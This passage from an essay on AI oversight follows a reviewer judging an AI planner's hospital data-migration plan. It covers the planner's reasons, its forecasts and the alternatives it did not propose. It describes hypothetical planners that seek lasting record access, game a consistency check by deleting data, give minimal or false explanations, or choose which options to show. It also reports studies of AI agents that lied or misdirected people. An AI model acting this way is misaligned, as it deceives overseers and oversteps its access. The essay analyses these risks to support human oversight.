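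It seems fair to call a consideration one of the planner's reasons when the plan changes with it in the way the consideration would justify. A planner that asks for write access when only it can do the repairs quickly, and stops asking when staff can do them just as quickly, is responding to the speed of the repairs as a reason. If the plan changes with something irrelevant, or doesn't change when it should, "cause" or "influence" is a more accurate word.

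The missing end date in Plan A may have a cause but no reason. For example, the plans that the model learned from may seldom have included an end date. If the reviewer asks the planner why it left out the date, it will probably give her a reason anyway.

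## Understanding the predicted consequences

Whatever led the planner to leave out the end date, the reviewer can ask what is likely to happen if nobody adds one. The answer is a forecast. To understand it, she needs to know the likely outcomes, including side effects, and how probable each one is. She also needs to know the evidence and assumptions behind the forecast.

It is easy to forget that understanding a forecast includes knowing what it is based on. Suppose a friend tells a traveller that the drive to the airport takes 40 minutes. He can repeat this forecast and set his alarm by it. If he also learns that she last made the drive on a Sunday morning, he can see that the forecast is unreliable for a drive at eight o'clock on a Monday.

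### Having a forecast and checking one

People can often check a forecast they couldn't have made. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Anyone with a notebook can check this over a year without knowing any meteorology. If a planner has a similarly good record, a reviewer could be justified in deferring to a forecast she can't reconstruct herself.

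Records are much less useful for rare events. Suppose the hospital's planner has managed 50 similar moves without a long outage. The planner would have this clean record 36% of the time if the true chance of a long outage were 2% per move (0.98⁵⁰), and 8% of the time if it were 5%. To be 95% confident that the chance is no higher than 2%, the hospital would need to see about 150 moves in a row without a long outage. Few planners will have done that many, and the earlier moves would have to resemble this one.

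### What the 2% covers

The planner forecasts a 2% chance that Plan A will cause an outage longer than four hours. The planner could have reached this figure in several ways, and the reviewer can't tell which from the figure alone.

| How the planner might have reached 2% | What the reviewer could check | How the figure could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| It counted 200 past moves, four of which had a long outage | Whether those hospitals resemble hers | Most of them may have been much smaller |
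| It simulated the move 1,000 times and had a long outage in 20 runs | Which failures the simulation can produce | A failure that nobody put into the simulation never happens in it |
| It wrote a figure like those in similar documents | How its earlier forecasts turned out | The figure may reflect how people write plans and not how moves go |

Even a well-founded 2% would cover only one kind of event. A five-hour outage and a five-day outage both count towards it, but three separate three-hour outages don't. The planner hasn't stated whether the forecast covers only the switch on day 9 or the whole period until the deletion on day 23. It also hasn't stated the forecast's assumptions, such as enough technicians being on duty on day 9.

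The plan could also go wrong without an outage. Doctors might see incorrect records, such as one missing a patient's allergy, and the planner gives no figure for this.

It also doesn't give one for what might happen through the maintenance account after the move. Suppose, for illustration, that each month there is a 0.1% chance that somebody misuses the account or it damages records by mistake. If the access ended with the move, the risk would be negligible. Because the access never ends, the risk accumulates to 5.8% over five years (1 − 0.999⁶⁰), nearly three times the chance of a long outage. Even if the 2% forecast is accurate, a reviewer who treated it as the whole risk of Plan A would badly underestimate that risk.

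### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A reviewer can sometimes predict the result of a plan without being able to predict its steps. A spectator at a chess game between a grandmaster and a club player can be almost certain that the grandmaster will win, but he can't predict her next move. If he could reliably predict her moves, he could play as well as she does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who doubted that writers could realistically portray characters much more intelligent than themselves. As a player gets better, an observer becomes less able to predict her individual moves and more confident about how the game will end. This differs from uncertainty about dice. A machine that chose its moves at random would also be hard to predict, but the observer would expect it to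 lose.

Chess ratings put a number on this confidence. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, her expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 per game. A spectator can work this out from the two ratings alone, so he can make a good forecast without understanding anything that happens on the board.

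However, he relies on assumptions he probably hasn't thought about. He assumes that the grandmaster is trying to win, and if somebody has paid her to lose, his forecast is worthless. He also relies on everyone agreeing on what counts as winning, and on ratings that summarise a long record of the same game under the same rules. A hospital that expects its planner to succeed because the planner is very capable makes similar assumptions with less support. It has to assume that the planner is aiming at a smooth move, so it again faces the difficulty of discovering the planner's reasons.

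The spectator also learns nothing about what the player will give up to win. This is fine in chess, where a grandmaster who sacrifices her queen and wins has lost nothing that matters. But a planner that gets the two copies of the records to match by day 9 may have harmed something else the hospital cares about. A reviewer who knows only that the planner is skilled can predict that the records will match, but little about side effects.

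Still, people can't entirely avoid relying on such forecasts. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who designs an intelligent system usually has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will choose to do. Similarly, the hospital's reviewer can't know in advance which records won't match or how the planner will repair each one, so if she approves step 2, it is because she expects a good result. She can, however, insist on seeing the repairs afterwards, as the spectator sees the moves.

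### Predicting what the camera will show

A landlord takes the battery out of a smoke alarm and promises his tenants that it won't go off tonight. He is right, but his prediction is about what people will observe, and the tenants take it as a prediction about whether there will be a fire.

In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described a version of this problem for AI systems in the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with so many locks, sensors and robotic arms that no person could operate it, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts the video that a camera in the vault would record. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would like, meaning one that ends with the diamond still in place.

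Some sequences of actions will keep the diamond safe. Others will let a thief take it and put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted videos could look identical, and both predictions would be accurate. A person who watched them would know exactly what the camera would record but not whether the diamond would be there.

To predict the second video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the thief and the screen in its internal states. This is the latent knowledge in the report's title. The obvious way to extract this knowledge is to train another system, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's internal states, using cases where people know the right answer.

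Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator would give the answer that matches what the predictor represents about the vault. A human simulator would work out what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. The two give different answers only when the video fools people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answers for training.

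Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training strategies that might favour the direct translator, and looked for a situation in which each would fail. For example, training could penalise complicated reporters. But if the predictor represents the vault in a way that has little in common with human concepts, translating it could take a more complicated reporter than simulating a person would. They wanted a strategy that would work even in the worst case, which is a demanding standard, and they didn't find one.

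Even a less advanced planner could cause this problem at the hospital. Suppose the copying has dropped an allergy from one patient's record. The planner can remove the mismatch by restoring the allergy in the new copy or, because its account can write to both sites, by deleting the allergy from the old copy. Either way, a program that compares the copies will report a match, and a forecast of "no mismatches on day 9" will come true.

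The reviewer cares whether any patient's record will differ from what the doctors entered, so she can ask for a forecast of that. She then needs a way to check the outcome that doesn't depend on anything the planner can change. For instance, staff could copy the records before step 2, store the copy where the maintenance account can't reach it, and compare the records against it afterward.

### Lead in Washington's water

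In the examples so far, planners know more than they reveal. Sometimes nobody knows about a consequence, even though everyone understands the plan and the reasons for it.

The Washington Aqueduct, which treats drinking water for the US capital, used chlorine for many years to keep the water free of germs in the pipes. Chlorine reacts with natural organic matter in water to form by-products that may cause cancer, and new federal rules set tighter limits on them. In November 2000 the Aqueduct therefore switched to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that forms fewer of these by-products. A reviewer would have easily understood both the switch and its purpose, and it did reduce the by-products.

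But many houses in Washington received their water through lead pipes. Over the years a crust of lead dioxide had formed inside these pipes, and it kept most of the lead out of the water. Lead dioxide is stable only in strongly oxidising water, and chloramine is a weaker oxidant than free chlorine. After the switch, the crust began to break down and release lead.

Under US rules, a water utility must act if more than a tenth of the homes it samples have over 15 parts per billion of lead in their water. In the year to June 2002, a tenth of the samples in Washington were above about 75 parts per billion. Many residents learned of the problem only when the *Washington Post* reported it in early 2004. Edwards, Triantafyllidou and Best (2009) found that the share of very young children in the city with high blood lead levels was more than four times higher in 2001–2003 than in 2000. In 2004 the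 Aqueduct began adding orthophosphate, which forms a protective layer inside the pipes, and lead levels in the water fell.

Nobody chose this outcome or accepted it as a tradeoff, so a reviewer who investigated intentions would not have found it. Checking the plan's causal links would not have helped her either. The chlorine killed germs and also kept the lead in the pipes, but nobody had added it to hold the lead, so no plan recorded the link that the switch would break.

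Similar cases would probably have been reassuring too. Other American cities had used chloramine for decades, and a forecast based on their experience would have given a low chance of trouble. But the comparison was only useful if their pipes had the same kind of crust, and a reviewer would have to suspect the crust before asking about it. Researchers worked out much of the chemistry only after the lead had appeared.

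Some consequences will therefore escape any reviewer, however carefully she reads. She may still do better by asking what the plan would remove and what that has been doing, including anything it wasn't designed to do. The Aqueduct could have asked this about chlorine, and the hospital could ask it about the old data centre. If the answer is uncertain, trying the plan on a small scale first can reveal effects that nobody forecast. The hospital might switch one clinic and wait a week, although this wouldn't catch a problem that takes a year to develop.

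### The transparency model

Experiments have tested what happens when people can see an agent's forecast before they decide about its plan. Many of them use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, where researchers also ran the convoy experiments with RoboLeader. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide the information that an agent can give its operator into three levels:

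- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed or fail, and how uncertain these projections are.

The transparency model's levels correspond roughly to steps, rationale and predicted consequences. The model borrows from a theory of situation awareness in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends them and then projects what will happen next, with each stage building on the one before. The model's levels are separate, however, and Chen, Procci and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed actions and the projected outcome, and so could approve a plan without knowing the reasons for it.

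The main tests involve a military base and six unmanned vehicles, two each for air, land and sea. A student plays the operator and receives a series of missions from a simulated commander. For each mission, an agent recommends a Plan A and offers a Plan B as a backup, and the student chooses between them. The agent's recommendation is right in five missions out of eight. In the other three it is wrong because the student has information the agent lacks, such as an update to the commander's intentions. A student who always followed the agent would choose correctly 62.5% of the time.

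Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, gave each student three blocks of eight missions. In one block the agent showed only its basic plan, in another it also showed its reasoning, and in the remaining block it showed its plan, reasoning, projections and uncertainty. The students chose best with all of this information, as they were more likely to accept the agent's recommendation when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

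The students had received projections and uncertainty together, so these results don't show whether the projections or the uncertainty helped. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews a replication with 53 students that separated them. One condition showed the plan and the reasoning, another added projections, and another added both projections and uncertainty. The interface also changed, with most of the information now in a separate area below the map.

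| | Mercado and colleagues | The replication with 53 students |
|---|---|---|
| Least information | Plan only | Plan and reasoning |
| Most information | Plan, reasoning, projections and uncertainty together | Plan, reasoning and projections, with uncertainty as a further addition |
| Best decisions | With the most information | With the most information |
| Workload | No significant difference | No significant difference |
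| Response time | No significant difference | Longer with the most information |
| Trust in the agent's suggestions | Highest with the most information | Highest with projections but no uncertainty |
| Usability ratings | Highest with the most information | Highest with projections, lowest once uncertainty was added |

In the replication, the students decided best with the display they found least usable, much as in the first convoy experiment. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* likewise reports that people's trust increased with the agent's transparency but stopped increasing when the interface included uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, also found that people in a base-defence task made better decisions and responded more slowly when they had more information. Their experiment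 may overlap with the replication, so it shouldn't count as a separate confirmation.

The projections probably helped because the students could combine them with what they knew. If the agent expects a boat to arrive first, and the student has learned that the commander no longer cares about speed, she can see that the forecast is true but no longer supports the plan. This is the most favourable case for showing people a forecast, because the agent's errors came from missing a fact the student already had, not from a consequence neither of them had thought of, as in Washington.

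Each condition in the experiments also contained everything in the one before it, so none of the students saw a forecast without the reasoning. The experiments therefore don't test the suggestion that a hurried operator could manage with just the plan and the projected outcome. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), including two of the model's originators, point out in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* that every decision was static, with no trial depending on the trials before it. A reviewer who approves a 23-day move, by contrast, would have to update her expectations as the work went on.

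### Whether people check the forecast

A reviewer can choose the right plan without understanding its consequences. The 2018 review describes an experiment that comes closer to testing that understanding. Participants watched for threats in a simulated environment while keeping track of a small robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. During the mission, the researchers asked them about the robot's situation, its reasons and what would happen to it next. Participants were better at predicting the robot's future state when its display included projections than when it showed only its situation and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty made no further difference.

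The effect was modest and hard to interpret. The display included the robot's predicted resource use and arrival time, so a participant could have answered some questions about the future by remembering them. Those answers wouldn't show that she could have made or checked the forecast herself.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) gives better evidence about checking, because its agent made mistakes that people could find. In the experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles with the help of a program called the Recommender, which was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked something in the environment, such as rain on one vehicle's route, or miscalculated the effect. The map showed the information a student needed to notice the mistake. For half of the missions, the students saw only how the Recommender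 weighed the vehicles' capabilities. For the other half, they also saw which conditions it had taken into account and their predicted effects on each vehicle.

With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they didn't reject any more of the wrong ones, even though the missing or mistaken item was now in front of them, and overall they became more inclined to agree. They had at most 25 seconds for each mission, which would discourage careful checking. Several earlier experiments with similar tasks had the same result, and the researchers suggest that people don't always examine the extra information closely enough to test the advice.

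The experiment also included something very like the hospital's 2%. About half of the students saw how confident the Recommender was in each piece of advice, and had learned that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Seeing the confidence levels made no overall difference to how well they chose. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice.

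Advice with a 60% chance of being right is worth following if there is nothing else to go on, so a student who relied only on the confidence levels should have accepted every recommendation. The levels could help only by showing her which recommendations to check more carefully. Confidence levels were more useful in an earlier experiment with pilots, which the 2024 paper describes. The automated advice about ice on the aircraft was right 89% of the time when the system had high confidence and only 25% when it had low confidence. Pilots who rejected all the low-confidence advice did well without checking any of it.

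A probability alone is therefore most useful when it would change the reviewer's decision. If she would refuse Plan A at a 20% chance of a long outage, a forecast of 30% is enough for her to refuse it, provided she trusts the forecast. A forecast of 2% gives her a reason to approve the plan but no reason to look further, even though the planner may have overlooked a condition that would be obvious to anyone who knows the hospital.

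The wider evidence is mixed. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on showing people what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. They found a generally favourable trend, especially where people responded to an agent's proposals, as a reviewer does, but the results varied with the task and display design. In one experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators supervised an agent that ran the whole plant, and they noticed fewer deviations when they had extra displays of the agent's activities. Twelve of the experiments used people with no expertise in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Rajabiyazdi statistically combined ten studies and couldn't conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

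None of these experiments gave people a reason to doubt how the agent arrived at its probabilities, or asked them to find a consequence it had left out. The hospital's reviewer needs to question the probabilities and look for missing consequences. A colleague could ask her what would have to go wrong for the 2% to become 20%. She might answer that the copying could run late and the planner could switch the clinics over on day 9 anyway. The colleague could then ask her to name two serious things that might happen without an outage. If she mentions wrong records and the maintenance account, she understands consequences of Plan A that the planner's forecast omits.

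She may still not know whether the 2% risk of an outage is worth accepting. Moving every patient's record carries some risk whoever plans it, and the answer depends on what else the hospital could do.

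## Understanding why the alternatives are worse

To decide whether to approve a plan, a reviewer has to compare it with the alternatives, so she needs to know what they are and what counts against them. A 2% chance of a long outage during a move to a new data centre would look alarming if the hospital could stay where it is at no risk, but reassuring if the old data centre's equipment were about to fail.

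A reviewer can know everything else about a plan without understanding why the alternatives are worse. For example, a tourist may know every change on a train journey, the reason for each one and the chance of missing a connection, but not know that a direct bus leaves from outside his hotel.

### Why this one rather than that one

People who ask why something happened usually have in mind something else that could have happened instead. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists have found about this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He calls what happened the fact and what the questioner expected the foil. A contrastive explanation explains why the fact happened and the foil didn't.

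The right answer to a "why" question depends on the foil, the alternative the asker expected. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

Planners' justifications often explain why a plan is better than one alternative but not why it is better than another. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), hunger explains why Adam ate an apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than a pear. Similarly, "Plan A moves the records to a modern data centre" explains why a hospital might choose Plan A over leaving the records where they are. It doesn't help anyone choose between Plan A and Plan B, which moves the records to the same place.

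In conversation, people are good at guessing which alternative, or foil, the other person has in mind. A planner also has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it can give a true and fluent answer to a question the reviewer wasn't asking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should reflect the decision-maker's own reasoning, so that the explanation can address the gap in it. In the hospital example, the planner would need to know which plan the reviewer would have proposed and why.

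### The smallest correction that makes the plan best

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) gave this idea a mathematical form in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They use "model" to mean a description of a planning problem, including the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. The planner and the reviewer have different models. A plan that is best in the planner's model but not in the reviewer's will puzzle her. An explanation is a set of corrections to her model that makes the plan best there too.

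Their example is a warehouse robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck in its arm, drive across the room and put the block down. The tucking looks like a wasted step to them. The robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in, and that one correction is enough to explain the step.

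Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and let C\*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The planner's model is Mₚ and the reviewer's is Mᵣ. The plan is the cheapest in the planner's model, so C(π, Mₚ) = C\*(Mₚ), but the reviewer can think of something cheaper, so C(π, Mᵣ) > C\*(Mᵣ). A complete explanation is a set of corrections E for which:

C(π, Mᵣ + E) = C\*(Mᵣ + E)

Once the reviewer accepts the corrections, she can't think of a better plan. The planner looks for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this by trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on. Every correction must agree with the planner's own model.

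To apply this to the hospital, suppose that the planner and the reviewer both judge plans by cost, and that the reviewer has three mistaken beliefs:

- She thinks six members of staff can edit records at the new data centre, but only two can.
- She thinks the copying will use disks sent by courier, but it will use a network link.
- She thinks the new data centre automatically closes outside accounts after 30 days, but it doesn't.

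With six people on the repairs, she expects Plan B to be ready by day 9 and cost $1.15m, less than Plan A. With two, the repairs would take until day 12, and overtime plus three more days of running both sites would add $100,000.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's model before the explanation | Day 9, $1.20m | Day 9, $1.15m | Plan B |
| Reviewer's model after the correction about staff | Day 9, $1.20m | Day 12, $1.25m | Plan A |

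The smallest complete explanation is therefore "only two members of staff can edit records at the new data centre". It is true and answers her question about Plan B, but it leaves her believing that the maintenance account will close by itself. The method doesn't correct that belief because it doesn't affect which plan is cheaper, although it may be why she isn't worried about the missing end date. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a planner that gives minimal explanations could count as lying by omission when it relies on the listener's false beliefs.

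A minimal explanation can also stop working when the reviewer learns something else. Suppose the person watching Fetch later discovers that the robot must lower its body before it moves. If she doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the body, the plan seems to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid after any further true corrections. For Fetch, it contains two facts: moving requires a lowered body, and tucking in the arm lowers it.

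Several explanations may be equally small. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value them differently even though they are equivalent in theory. The planner chooses which one to give, so it has some control over what the reviewer learns.

The method also assumes that the reviewer can work out the best plan from a correct model as well as the planner can. This is a strong assumption when the planner is more capable than she is. The commentators who watched AlphaGo play Move 37 knew the rules of Go and could see the board, so the method would have found nothing to correct in their models of the game, and many would still have thought the move was a blunder.

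### Explaining a robot's route

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people in a follow-up paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the main experiment, 27 participants played a game in which a robot searched a building after a disaster. Each participant had an old map, while the robot knew where rubble had blocked some paths and where new ones had opened. The robot showed its route, and the participant had to judge whether it was the best one available or merely one that worked.

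Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. Each explanation took five points off their score and appeared as changes to their map. Some explanations showed every difference between the maps, some showed the smallest set of differences that proved the route was best, and some showed only the differences that concerned the robot's route, which weren't always enough to prove it was best.

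Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly made the correct judgement. They also generally recognised when an explanation of the robot's own route proved only that the route would work. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

This is good evidence that people can use such corrections, but the task was an easy case for the method. Everyone agreed that the best route was the lowest-cost one, and the robot never gave a false explanation. When it gave a complete explanation of its best route, "best" was always the right answer, so a participant who believed every such explanation would have scored as well as one who checked it.

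In a companion experiment, 22 people had to explain routes to a teammate with a faulty map. Those who could include as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps, while those who had to use as little information as possible mostly found the smallest complete explanation. Some also wrote comments comparing the route with particular alternatives, including the cost of each, so they seemed to think that correcting the map was not enough.

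The main experiment also shows that avoiding the need for explanations can lead to worse plans. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Routes that already looked best on the participant's old map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. The two cost averages come from partly different maps, so the comparison is rough. But a reviewer who approved only plans that already made sense to her could end up with much worse ones. Participants also asked for an explanation of about a third of the routes, even when those routes matched their map.

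### Best by whose measure

The method shows that a plan is best by the measure in the planner's model, but the reviewer may have a different measure. Suppose she would pay $50,000 to keep an AI system from having permanent access to patients' records. For her, Plan B is better than Plan A, whatever the facts about staffing.

There is no mathematical difference between correcting a mistake and changing someone's values, because a model includes goals and costs as well as facts about rubble. If the reviewer attaches a cost to lasting access and the planner doesn't, the planner could "explain" Plan A by correcting her cost to zero. She would then agree that Plan A is best, but only because she had given up her objection.

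One remedy is to let the reviewer reject a correction. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant for emergency commanders that allows this. In their example, RADAR proposes a plan for fighting several fires that includes steps to alert a fire chief. When the commander asks why, it lists two facts missing from its picture of what she knows: somebody must alert the chief before sending rescuers, and somebody must alert the chief before sending big engines. She accepts the first and rejects the second, so RADAR corrects its own model and draws up a new plan.

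Another remedy is to turn the reviewer's question into an instruction to the planner. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a person who asks "why not do it this way?" adds a constraint to the planning problem. The planner finds a plan that satisfies it, and the person compares that plan with the original. She doesn't have to state her values in advance, because she can see what the constraint makes worse and decide whether it is worth it.

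If the hospital's reviewer asked why the planner's account needs to write to the records, the planner would rule out that access and return Plan B. If she asked why the access doesn't end on day 9, the planner would return Plan A with an extra step in which someone closes the account, at almost the same cost. The second answer is much more useful to her, but she gets it only if she thinks to ask that question.

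If a planner shows her one plan in which staff do the repairs, and that plan is worse than Plan A, it doesn't follow that every such plan is worse. Another might use staff from a neighbouring hospital and finish by day 9. The comparison shows that Plan A is better than all of them only if the planner has found the best plan that satisfies her constraint.

### Explanations that are false

A small change to model reconciliation allows it to produce lies. The published method accepts only corrections that agree with the planner's own model. Without that restriction, the planner can search for any change to the reviewer's beliefs that would make its plan seem best, and the shortest such change may well introduce a false belief.

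Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe a rescuer searching a damaged building who takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. To explain this truthfully, he would have to describe every blockage. He could instead say that a single door is blocked, which is untrue but explains the route just as well. At the hospital, the planner could similarly say that staff have no permission to edit records at the new data centre, which would rule out Plan B in one sentence.

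Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people recruited online what they thought of such behaviour. Some imagined misleading a human teammate, some imagined misleading a robot, and some judged a robot that misled a person. Across the scenarios, people tended to be strongly for or against it. They were more receptive to the untrue explanation than to some other kinds of deception, and about 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of it. Most approval disappeared when participants learned that the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot.

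Participants were more accepting of an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route. Among those with a human teammate, more than half approved and only 15% objected. Requiring planners to give their actual reasons would therefore hold them to a stricter standard than many people seem to expect from one another.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that lying takes more computation than telling the truth, because there are far more false corrections to search than true ones. This is somewhat reassuring about planning programs of this kind, but a language model doesn't write explanations by searching a list of corrections. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after an AI system gave its verdict. Some also saw explanations written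 by the language model GPT-3. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones, even though GPT-3 was far weaker than current models.

A planner can also mislead without stating anything false. *Trilemma* (2026) tested AI agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task conflicted. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 41 made false claims, and 66 others misdirected people without making any specific false claim. Of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 5, four made false claims and 11 mostly misdirected. An instruction against lying didn't reduce either behaviour. The agents were under pressure that a planner may not face, so these rates don't show how often planners mislead their reviewers. But the results suggest that a reviewer who checks every statement in an explanation would catch only the less common kind of deception.

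The hospital's reviewer can check a false claim about permissions by phoning the staff, but she has nothing to check if the planner has left out an option.

### Who draws up the list

An estate agent shows a couple three of the 40 houses for sale in their price range. She describes each one accurately, and the couple can explain exactly why they prefer the second. The agent still had more influence than the couple on where they will live, because she ruled out 37 houses and they ruled out two.

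The hospital's planner has presented two plans but left out a better one, which is Plan A with a closing date for the account. Plan B is slower and more expensive than Plan A, and slightly more likely to cause a long outage. A reviewer could understand perfectly why Plan B is worse by those measures and approve Plan A for that reason, without considering the better plan.

Information theory gives a way to measure this kind of influence in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, so picking one house out of eight takes three bits, or three questions that each halve the list.

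Suppose the reviewer would be satisfied with any plan that costs less than $1.3m, finishes within two weeks and has at most a 5% chance of a long outage, and that 1,000 possible plans meet these conditions. The planner proposes one of them and she approves it. Choosing one plan from 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, and nobody examined that choice.

Most of those bits are probably harmless. Many of the plans will differ only in details that somebody has to settle, such as which clinic's records the planner copies first. But suppose one of the 1,000 plans gives the planner lasting access to the records. A planner that picked at random would propose that plan once in 1,000 times, whereas one that was trying to get lasting access could propose it every time, and it would still meet the reviewer's conditions.

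### How much a choice can express

In Drexler's open agency model, people choose among many competing proposals, which should leave less to any single planner. One reader of his post about the model used a similar calculation to question how much this choice achieves. A proposal for a difficult task contains at least several kilobytes of information and takes time to read, so even on a very generous estimate, nobody could afford to have people read more than about four billion proposals. Choosing one of four billion expresses about 32 bits of preference, a thousandth of the 32,000 bits in a four-kilobyte proposal.

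The reader suggested using feedback instead. The planner writes two proposals, a person says which is better, and the planner writes two more that take the answer into account. Each comparison conveys at most one bit of information.

| Proposals that people read | Bits expressed by picking the best one | Bits expressed by comparing them in pairs, with new proposals each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
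| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 512 |
| About 4.3 billion | 32 | About 2.1 billion |

A reviewer who only picks the best plan has to read twice as many plans to convey one more bit of information, so asking the planner for 20 plans instead of 10 gives her very little extra influence.

However, the comparison with the size of a proposal exaggerates the problem. Much of a plan follows from its goal and the facts. For example, the planner must copy the records before deleting the old copy, whatever the reviewer prefers. People also express many of their preferences before any proposal exists, when they write down the goal, budget and limits.

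A reviewer can express far more through conditions than through choices. A condition that reduces the number of acceptable plans from N to n gives log₂(N/n) bits, so one that rules out half of the 1,000 plans gives one bit, and one that only a single plan meets gives about 10. In a few seconds, the reviewer can require that the maintenance account's access end on day 9, which rules out every plan with lasting access without her reading any of them.

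This works only for risks she has thought of. Competing proposals can help her notice other risks, because one proposal may include a step that the rest lack. If one planner's proposal closes the account on day 9 and another's doesn't, she can ask why. But planners that learned from similar documents may all leave out the same step.

### A question that clear steps don't answer

People who work with AI agents run into the same difficulty. For *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues first built a simple Microsoft Excel agent that worked one step at a time. It described each step in plain language, highlighted the cells it changed and waited for the user to continue. Eight people used it to calculate restocking orders for a food warehouse.

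Participants liked the steps and found the work easier to verify, but the descriptions didn't explain the agent's choices. One participant pointed out that there had been several options and the agent hadn't explained "why it chose that [specific] option". Five were reluctant to change a step because they couldn't predict how that would affect later ones. Participants also complained that they couldn't compare alternatives or undo a step. All eight wanted something like a "second pair of eyes", and several wanted help with what one of them called "unknown unknowns".

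The researchers then built a fuller version called PISTA. It explains each step, answers questions about it and suggests changes the user might not have considered. When a user changes a step that later steps depend on, PISTA keeps the original version and creates a new branch, so the user can switch between the two and compare results.

Sixteen people each did one task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Fifteen used the branches, more than used any other feature the researchers counted. When explaining what the agent had done and why, participants made an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 with the ordinary agent. They also noticed slightly more problems per session with PISTA (2.12 against 1.75).

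In this small experiment, understanding more hardly improved people's results. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary agent. One participant reported trusting PISTA more and so not needing to check as thoroughly, which might offset some of the benefit. The researchers counted how much people could say about the agent's actions but didn't test whether they knew why the other options were worse.

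PISTA's suggestions come from an AI model too, so the user relies on the model to choose which alternatives to suggest. Comparing branches is easy in a spreadsheet because a user can try both and discard one. The hospital can't move its patients' records twice to see which way goes better, so its reviewer has to compare most of the alternatives without trying them.

### Which alternatives a reviewer needs to understand

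No reviewer can examine 1,000 plans, so a rule requiring it would block every plan. A rule that covers only the alternatives the planner lists is easy to satisfy, because the planner can list a few bad ones. A workable rule has to identify particular alternatives that the planner doesn't choose.

Doing nothing is the clearest case. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* suggests that when a question has no obvious foil, people take it to mean "rather than not doing it". A reviewer who asks "Why Plan A?" may therefore want to know why the hospital should move its records at all, and a comparison with Plan B doesn't tell her. She might ask how often the old data centre fails. If it has a 0.5% chance of a long outage each year, and the new one never fails, the hospital needs four years to make up for a 2% risk during the move. If the old site's chance is 10% a year, it needs less than three months.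 Doing nothing can also mean waiting six months, which might be better than moving now or never moving. Doctors often have a legal duty to tell patients about reasonable alternatives, including no treatment.

The reviewer should also understand what is wrong with the plan she would have proposed herself. If she can't say why Plan A is better than her own idea, she either lacks a fact or has noticed something the planner missed. It may help to write down her own plan before she reads the planner's, although participants in the hiring experiment who decided first still discounted what only they knew.

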